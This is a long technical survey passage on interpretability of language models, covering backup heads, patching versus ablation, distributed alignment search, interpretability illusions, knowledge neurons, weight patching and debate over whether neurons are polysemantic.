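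An experiment on the intact model can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main components are removed. They therefore removed the three main heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much this increased the effect of removing each one. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with at most 67 per cent for rankings based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

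However, these heads don't act as backups under every kind of ablation. Gong and colleagues set head outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with values from a corrupted prompt. Under the second method, three of the four backups most similar to the main heads had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were intact, but another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

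Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair is a counterweight that was already active before the ablation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, they gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from one or two important neurons, and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. They describe that contribution as

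E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the difference between true and false is gone, and −1 for the reversed signal. A component with negative γ opposes the signal, so its contribution to the correct verdict rises as the signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model and eventually +3.9 as the reversed signal became stronger.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is good evidence against the idea that these components switch on only after damage, although it comes mainly from one task.

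A proportional counterweight does not by itself produce a gap between the two patches, because the net effects still add up across features. For example, if copying a feature directly adds 3 to the metric and a counterweight subtracts 1, the net effect is 2. Backups that activate only after several components have failed can produce a gap, because they make the effect of one component depend on the others.

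### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a completely linear network. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model in which several components add to the residual stream and a linear readout determines the answer. If component i has strength f_i and affects the readout by β_i per unit, then

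change from patching = β_i (f_i,clean − f_i,corr)

change from ablation = −β_i f_i,corr

where both interventions take place in the corrupted run. Patching depends on the difference between the runs, while ablation depends on the component's value in one of them. Neither change puts a limit on the other.

Suppose two components each have the value 1 in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run. The readout is their sum, which is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. The model answers A if the readout is positive and B if it is negative. Copying either component raises the corrupted readout to +0.5, so the answer changes to A, although recovery is only 50 per cent. Removing either component instead raises the corrupted readout only to −0.5, so the answer remains B. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer when patched, but neither is necessary for the original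 answer. Feature C in the earlier ranking example is the opposite case, since copying it did nothing and zeroing it did the most damage.

Khemais also found the disagreement in small transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. In one of them, patching the output of a single MLP gave a median recovery of 104 per cent and changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases. Ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57 per cent of the answers correct. The theorem assumes that the other components stay the same after an ablation. Across 39 ablations in these networks, its predictions were usually less accurate when the components interacted more.

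### Removing one direction is not enough

Ablating a variable instead of a component has a further problem. Researchers often train a linear classifier, called a probe, to read a variable from the residual stream, then delete the direction the probe uses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang shows that the variable is usually still there after the deletion, so researchers can't conclude that the model didn't need it just because the model still works.

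The simplest example is an activation (y, y), which stores the same variable twice. A probe may read the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the variable is still present and a new probe can read it perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second.

Jiang found both outcomes in small sequence models. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe was still 100 per cent accurate. On two other tasks, tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and tracking a series of permutations, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent.

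Jiang then kept deleting directions and training new probes until the probes did no better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On the same two tasks, these deletions removed 78 to 98 per cent of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9 per cent. So the variables that had seemed unnecessary were in directions the models needed.

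Even this test is incomplete, since a variable may remain encoded in a form that no linear probe can decode. In one trained network, probe accuracy fell to chance, but the model still solved the task.

The same check would be useful after removing SAE features. Gemma-2-2B kept much of its copying ability without its top 50 induction features. Training a new probe could show whether the repeated token could still be decoded from the rest of the residual stream.

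### Experiments that can tell the cases apart

The easiest test is to copy the same features in both directions, from the clean run to the corrupted one and back. A small gain in the corrupted run with a large loss in the clean run suggests that the features need others to work, as in the threshold example. A large gain with a small loss suggests redundancy. Both tests should copy values between the runs instead of setting them to zero, because zeroing measures a different quantity, as Khemais's theorem shows.

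The sign of the interaction doesn't identify the mechanism, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions both for heads that detect a repeated name and for heads that push towards the wrong answer. When the researchers ablated the heads that use the first group's information, the first group lost influence and the second group did less harm.

A second design is to patch random subsets of many sizes and plot average recovery against subset size. With ten equal features, recovery in an additive network rises in a straight line, by 10 points per feature. In the threshold network, recovery stays at zero until the ninth feature, and in the redundant network it reaches 100 per cent with the first. The sizes have to cover the whole range, because if each feature were included with a probability of one half, only about 1 per cent of the subsets would contain the nine or ten features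 that the threshold network needs.

Researchers can also measure the interaction between two features directly:

I_ij = m_ij − m_i − m_j + m_0

where m_ij is the metric after copying both, m_i and m_j are the metrics after copying one, and m_0 is the metric with neither. In the redundant network this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the threshold network it is 0, because copying two features does as little as copying one. The pair interacts only if exactly seven of the other eight features already have their clean values. A researcher who tested every pair in the corrupted run would find no interactions at all, so pair tests should also start from partly patched runs.

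Testing every pair of features soon takes a lot of compute. 200 features form 19,900 pairs, but dividing them into ten groups of 20 leaves only 45 pairs of groups. One can also adapt the method of Gong and colleagues and measure each feature's effect with a chosen group present and again with that group removed. They prove that the difference between the two effects equals the sum of all interactions between a component and the group, including those that involve three or more components.

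Ablating components in groups can reveal effects that change sign depending on whether other components are intact. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the known circuit for indirect object identification, and the logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

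## Subspaces between a few features and the whole stream

A capability can involve many SAE features but occupy only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Patching three of those features then recovers little of the capability, while patching the right two or six dimensions may recover as much as patching the whole stream. In the simplest case, feature splitting produces several features along a single direction, but the features can also point in different directions within the same small subspace.

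### A quantity on a circle

Suppose a model stores the time as an angle θ, like the hour hand of a clock:

h = cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are directions of length one at right angles to each other. An SAE could represent this circle with twelve features, one pointing towards each hour on the clock face. Any time is then a sum of the two nearest features, so each feature is active only on a short arc, within an hour of its own position. At half past one, the features for one and two o'clock each have a value of 0.52, and the other ten are zero.

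Four features, at three, six, nine and twelve o'clock, could reconstruct every point equally well, but their values would add up to as much as 1.41. With twelve features the sum never exceeds 1.04, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set.

Now suppose the clean prompt is about half past one and the corrupted prompt about half past six. A researcher copies the features for one, two and three o'clock. This adds the clean time but leaves the features for six and seven o'clock active, so the later layers receive a vector that has only about half its normal length and points at four o'clock, a time that appeared in neither prompt.

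Copying all four features that differ would work for this pair, but other pairs need other features. If the times are spread evenly around the clock, each feature contributes an equal share of the required change on average:

| What the patch copies | Average share of the change transferred |
|---|---|
| 3 of 12 features | 25% |
| 3 of 120 features | 2.5% |
| One direction in the plane | 50% |
| The whole plane | 100% |

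The number of features needed depends on the size of the dictionary, but the model uses two dimensions regardless. Choosing the features separately for each pair would show that few are active at once, but not that they all lie in one plane. A better test is to patch the projection onto the subspace that the chosen features span. The directions for one, two and three o'clock span the plane, so this patch transfers 100 per cent, whereas copying the values of the same three features transfers 25 per cent.

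### How a model counts characters

Language models seem to store some quantities along curves of this kind. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to work out how long the current line is, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model broke lines correctly by the third line.

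A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. In one with 10 million features, ten responded to the number of characters in the line so far. One of these was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. Usually two were active at a time.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features approximated the curve closely, with slight kinks at the features.

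The model represents the count in more than one dimension, although a linear regression on the residual stream predicted it with an R² of 0.985. Placing 150 positions along one direction would either make them hard to tell apart or require some very long vectors. The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count, which they couldn't do in one dimension, so that it lines up, at a slight offset, with a similar curve for the width. They then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

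Two interventions tested whether the model uses the subspace. In one, the researchers set the leading principal components to zero at an early layer. This greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. In the other, they changed the count that the model seemed to perceive. The prompt's last line was 42 characters long, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. They replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

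x̃ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, setting the count at the earlier token six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the averages was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

This is good evidence that a quantity with ten dictionary features can influence behaviour through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues did not report patching a few of the ten features or copying the whole residual stream, so their result doesn't directly measure the gap between the two. The computation of the count is also distributed across many attention heads. Five important heads in the first layer each write almost along a single line, and only the sum of their outputs forms a curve. Together these five predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raise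 this to 0.97.

A shape that fits one range of counts may not fit another. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a fixed helix for character counts at layer 5. The helix explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the base model over counts from 20 to 300. Zeroing its three dimensions had little effect within the original range but increased line-breaking errors as lines became wider. Ablating a subspace on a narrow set of prompts can therefore underestimate how much the model relies on it.

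### Distributed alignment search

Gurnee and colleagues could find their subspace by averaging because they knew the count at every token. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from the effects of patching it. They explain the idea with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs, p and q, are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

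h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we want to copy p from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1), which should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false", because the network represents p along a single direction that involves both neurons. If we instead rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p. Copying that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer changes to "true".

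In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that might describe how the model solves the task, and choose one of its variables.
2. Choose a place in the model and a number of dimensions, k.
3. Run the model on two inputs, called the base and the source, and multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the rest of the model compute its output.
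5. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base input if the chosen variable had its value from the source.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the model's output closer to that answer, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

After training on many pairs, the researcher measures the interchange accuracy, which is how often the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. As before, the patch uses a projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, but now the subspace is learned in training. The researcher chooses k, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k too.

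Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both unmatched. DAS found subspaces for the two comparisons with an interchange accuracy of up to 100 per cent on the training pairs, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60 per cent. A researcher who patched only neurons might have concluded that the network does not compute the comparisons separately.

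High accuracy can also be misleading. In a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implied another, as "taxi" implies "car". Its accuracy was 100 per cent, but a second rotation could split the subspace almost perfectly into parts that represent the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore contained the information needed to work out the relation, but the model may not have worked it out yet.

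### The MIB comparison

The benchmark *MIB*, whose overall ranking came up earlier, compares DAS with several ways of choosing what to patch. For neurons (here, coordinates of the activation vector), principal components and SAE features, it trains a mask that selects the most useful ones. The table gives interchange accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

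| What the patch copies | Position of the answer (science questions) | Position of the answer (colour questions) | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
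| Whole vector | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

Copying the whole vector usually sets the upper limit when researchers measure recovery, but it does worst on average here because *MIB* also tests precision. A patch for a city's continent has to change answers about the continent without changing answers about its country or language, and copying the whole vector changes all of them. When the variable was the answer itself, copying the whole vector reached 100 per cent at the best layer on both kinds of multiple-choice question.

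The comparison between DAS and SAE features is somewhat unfair, because DAS learns its directions from the task while the SAEs were trained on general text. But the neurons weren't learned from the task either, and with the same kind of mask they did better than the SAE features in all four columns. A small k also can't easily explain the SAE result, since the mask could select many features. These SAEs probably split up the variables in a way that makes them hard to isolate, even though a learned subspace isolates them fairly well.

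DAS does not always succeed. For the carried 1 in Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 31 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the whole vector, and *MIB* describes the results for that model as no better than chance. The model may not use a variable for the carried 1, or may not store it in a linear subspace.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two later, more flexible extensions of DAS from a single team. A version with a simple nonlinear function raised the average in Llama 3.1 from 75 to 84 per cent for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 per cent for its country, but it did not help with the carried 1, scoring 53 per cent against 54. A version with an additional small network did about as well on the cities. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables that the model does not contain, and they call for more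 controls.

### A patch that works where the whole layer fails

Even an ordinary linear subspace can raise this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

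| What the patch copies | Hidden neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) combines disconnected neuron 1 with dormant neuron 2. The two runs differ along it because neuron 1 differs. To make the projections match, the patch has to move the activation along this direction, which also changes neuron 2 from 0 to 2 and raises the output to 5. Copying both neurons in full has no effect, because neuron 2 is zero in both runs.

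Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. The model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream at the last token, and later heads use it to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier research found no important role for it. Its output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on the rest of the model.

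They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden layer and one in the residual stream just after the MLP, then tested both on new names and sentences. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the incorrect name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the patch.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed |
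|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, even though patching the entire hidden layer slightly helped the model give the correct answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to locate information in a layer that does not normally pass it on. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Using 100 dimensions instead of one made the illusion only slightly stronger.

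They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one MLP direction could make the model complete a sentence with the wrong object, while patching the whole hidden layer had almost no effect. So being able to change a fact by editing a layer is weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

### The reply, and what remains of the objection

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include a disconnected part. In the toy network, they test neuron 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal, by removing this part. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Neuron 3 keeps 20 per cent of its effect, so it fails the test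 even though it is a genuine direction.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, it transfers the full effect, but so does the remaining part of (1, 1, 0), because both point along (0, 2, 1). With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the genuine direction from the supposedly illusory one in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is not sufficient by itself. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of axes would swap the roles of the two directions. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating the MLP and the rest of the residual stream as separate components, which is reasonable if the question is where a computation takes place.

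Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too weak to matter, since the MLP patch changed only 4.2 per cent of predictions. They point out that the logit difference can halve when a probability shifts only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But before the patch, GPT-2's average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The patch reduces the difference by 46.7 per cent, which leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. That is a large change for a layer that seems to contribute nothing. Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

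Wu and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 with an interchange accuracy of about 70 per cent, while no single attention head in that layer scored above zero. They conclude that the information about name position is distributed across heads. Accuracy can hide partial contributions from single heads, but the result resembles the one for character counts, in that many heads contribute to a variable that occupies very few dimensions of the stream.

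Given this objection, a successful subspace patch still shows only that changing those dimensions is enough to change the output, not that the model normally uses them for this purpose. Patching the whole component is an easy check. If that has no effect but patching a small subspace inside it does, the subspace patch has probably created a route the model does not normally use, or separated effects that usually cancel.

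The residual stream is less vulnerable than an MLP because no information at that token can bypass it. Makelov and colleagues also checked that later heads read the direction they had found. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This result and the tests on new prompts are good evidence that GPT-2 represents the position of the repeated name along roughly one dimension. If so, a low score from a few SAE features at the same site would reflect how the dictionary represents that dimension, not how widely the model spreads the information.

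## The search for capability neurons

Researchers looked for capabilities in single neurons before SAEs became a common tool. A capability neuron is one they think is responsible, alone or with a few others, for a skill or a body of knowledge. An advantage of patching neurons instead of SAE features is that copying all of them leaves no reconstruction error, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant. If a few neurons produced a skill, researchers could transfer it without training an SAE.

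### Finding candidates

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many to study one at a time, so researchers first rank them by attribution. As with SAE features, a neuron's attribution score is the difference in its activation between two runs multiplied by the gradient of the metric. The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that neither factor is enough on its own. Many neurons with large gradients barely differed in activation between the runs, many that differed a lot had tiny gradients, and neither group transferred the behaviour. The neurons with the highest scores also had sharper activation peaks, about twice the average height.

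Sparse probing locates information in a model without testing whether the model uses it. A researcher trains a linear classifier to recognise something, such as French text, from only k neurons, then varies k. If the classifier does nearly as well with one neuron as with hundreds, that neuron carries the information by itself. Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues used this method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to look for more than 100 concepts in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to have a single purpose, including one for French text. In the early layers, neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, and only their combination identified it reliably. As models grew, some concepts gained a neuron of their own, others split into narrower concepts, and others stayed much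 the same.

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds, so researchers ablate the candidate neurons, patch them, or edit their weights and see whether the capability changes.

### What a claim has to show

A claim that one neuron is responsible for adding two-digit numbers needs evidence that the neuron is necessary and sufficient for the task, that its role is specific to addition, and that the result holds for new inputs.

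If the neuron is necessary, disabling it should impair addition much more than disabling other neurons that are equally active. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because backup components can compensate for the loss of a neuron that the model normally uses for addition.

If a single neuron is sufficient for two-digit addition, copying its clean value into a corrupted run should restore the right sum. This is a demanding test because two two-digit numbers have 179 possible sums, and a neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector to the residual stream. It could plausibly switch addition on or indicate that there is a 1 to carry, but it is unlikely to supply the whole answer.

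Specificity matters because a neuron that raises the logits of all digits might be necessary for addition, but disabling it would also impair the model's predictions of dates and page numbers.

Finally, the effect has to appear with numbers and phrasings that weren't used to choose the neuron, because otherwise it may be due to luck. Even if all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL were irrelevant and their measured effects were normally distributed noise, the largest effect would typically be about 4.6 standard deviations above the average.

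### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim of this kind concerns facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They gave it several phrasings of each fact, such as the capital of a country, and scored each neuron by integrating a gradient:

A_i = a_i ∫₀¹ P′(αa_i) dα

Here a_i is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of the right word when the neuron's activation is z, and P′ is the derivative of P. Keeping only the neurons that scored highly across most phrasings of a fact left about four of BERT's 36,864.

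Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The neurons were also fairly specific, since two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 of them on average and facts about different relations shared 0.1. Dai and colleagues then edited the weights through which these neurons write to the residual stream, which changed BERT's answer to a chosen new one for about a third of the facts they tried, while the same edit to random neurons never worked.

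The ablation result is weaker than it looks because the method selects neurons whose removal does damage. The integral above equals P(a_i) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero, so some damage is guaranteed on the phrasings used in the search. A 29 per cent drop also leaves much of the knowledge in place. If the right answer had a probability of 0.60, it would still have 0.43 and might well remain the model's first choice.

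Editing seemed to offer independent support, since changing a fact at a particular place suggests that the model stores it there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used activation patching to measure how much each layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, contributed to recalling each of many facts, and then edited those facts at different layers. The patching results were of almost no use in predicting where an edit would succeed, and edits often worked well at layers that patching had not identified as important. An edit can evidently override the old answer without changing the place where the model stores it.

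This finding removes one common argument for placing facts in a particular location, but it does not rule out that facts have a location.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the neurons hold knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, they applied the same search to grammar, for example to the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun. The search found small groups of neurons that behaved much like the ones for facts, so it can't distinguish knowledge of the world from a tendency to produce certain words together. Ablating the neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred.

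They also proposed stricter tests of editing. If a researcher changes the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and it should answer consistently when the question uses a synonym. Edited models often failed these tests. The first test may be too strict, however, because unedited models have the same weakness. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Failing it may reflect how language models learn facts in general, rather than a mistake in locating the neurons.

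### Where a capability is computed and where its result passes through

Activation patching can make a component that only passes on a result look as important as the one that computes it, as the "Nobel Peace" example showed. A component computes a result if its weights produce that result from inputs that don't already contain it.

In a toy example, a base model and its fine-tuned version each contain a chain of two components. Component 1 computes s = w₁x, and component 2 computes t = w₂s. The fine-tuned model has w₁ = w₂ = 1. The base model has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so training changed only component 1. For an input of x = 1, t is 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model.

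| Intervention | Output when applied to component 1 | Output when applied to component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing its activation in the fine-tuned model | 0 | 0 |
| Copying its fine-tuned activation into the base model | 1 | 1 |
| Copying its fine-tuned weights into the base model | 1 | 0 |

Ablation and activation patching can't tell the two components apart, but copying the weights can.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to instruction following. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models on six tasks with easily checked requirements, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters. For each task, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with the instruction and the same prompts without it. They counted a patch as restoring part of the model's internal response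 to the instruction if it made the base model's activation more similar to this direction.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B. Activation patching between the base and tuned versions mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching, which gave the base model the tuned weights of one head or neuron at a time, identified more neurons in early layers. To compare the two groups, the researchers disabled each in the tuned model and restored each in the base model. On the capital-letters task, disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them brought only a limited recovery. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them brought a substantially larger recovery.

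Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons supply the signal while the heads collect and route it. Other evidence fits this. The important heads attended much more to the instruction in the tuned model than in the base model. The researchers also traced back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that seemed to supply them, and found that weight patching had selected an average of 35 per cent of those neurons. The two methods are not fully independent, though, because both score a neuron by how its weight change affects the same marker direction.

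The neurons are also numerous. To test whether neurons found for one task helped with the others, the researchers restored 2,000 early neurons at a time, just under 1 per cent of the model's total. Recovery was usually strongest on the task they had chosen the neurons for, so the groups were partly task-specific. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a relatively small set could cause a sudden collapse. This resembles the threshold example, in which ten features had little effect until nearly all were present.

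Weight patching can also miss essential components because it finds only what training changed. In the table, component 2 is essential to the output, but copying its weights does nothing because the base model already has them. A base model can likewise already write in capitals and parse an instruction, so the early neurons are better candidates for what instruction tuning added than for everything that instruction following requires. In most cases, Sun and colleagues also had to select neurons using a gradient approximation. Its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with those from exact weight patching by 80 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model but by only 49 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter one.

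### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Researchers turned from neurons to SAEs in large part because they believed most neurons were too polysemantic to understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was largely mistaken. He had helped establish it by co-authoring the 2020 work on image models that introduced its standard examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

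The most famous example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that the network packed unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks both are instances of a V shape. IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table activates it too. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

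The new description is more convincing than "cats and cars" because it covers more images, including some that do not activate the neuron. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, mentions a dobermann's face and a snail's shell as examples of these. But a person can find a similarity between almost any two objects, so such a description has to predict the neuron's responses to images that its author has not yet seen.

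Cammarata also withdraws the original example of a superposition circuit. He and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons in a way that let later neurons recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

His alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning during training and then gains others, each related to the one before. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The first and last meanings may look unrelated even though every step makes sense. Under superposition, a network puts concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, whether or not they are related.

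These explanations predict different side effects of an ablation. If recursive generalization is right, disabling a neuron should mostly damage related abilities, whereas under superposition it could damage unrelated ones.

The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of them became easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons stayed the same, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

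This does not settle the question for language models, where the essay's audits are preliminary. In current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

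Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is about four percentage points, too small to explain the increase. Better tools may explain much of it, but so may a different standard for what counts as one meaning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, warns against comparing the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures directly. Those figures also come from two different models.

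Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and closely related meanings. His example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates more weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which could count as three meanings or one theme depending on how strict the judge is. The neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

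Even if the audit is right, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons that write into a stream of 5,120 dimensions. If most of these neurons have distinct meanings that later layers use, their output directions must overlap, so readable neurons would be a reason to expect superposition in the stream. The essay challenges the inference from a puzzling neuron to superposition. That inference was always unsafe because, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already pointed out, neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

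### Objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too lenient about what counts as a single meaning, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also argues, in the Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does may be feasible but guaranteeing a full account is much harder, and that a harmless-looking neuron could have a different role in combination with others. In Qwen3-32B, which has about 3.3 million poles, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

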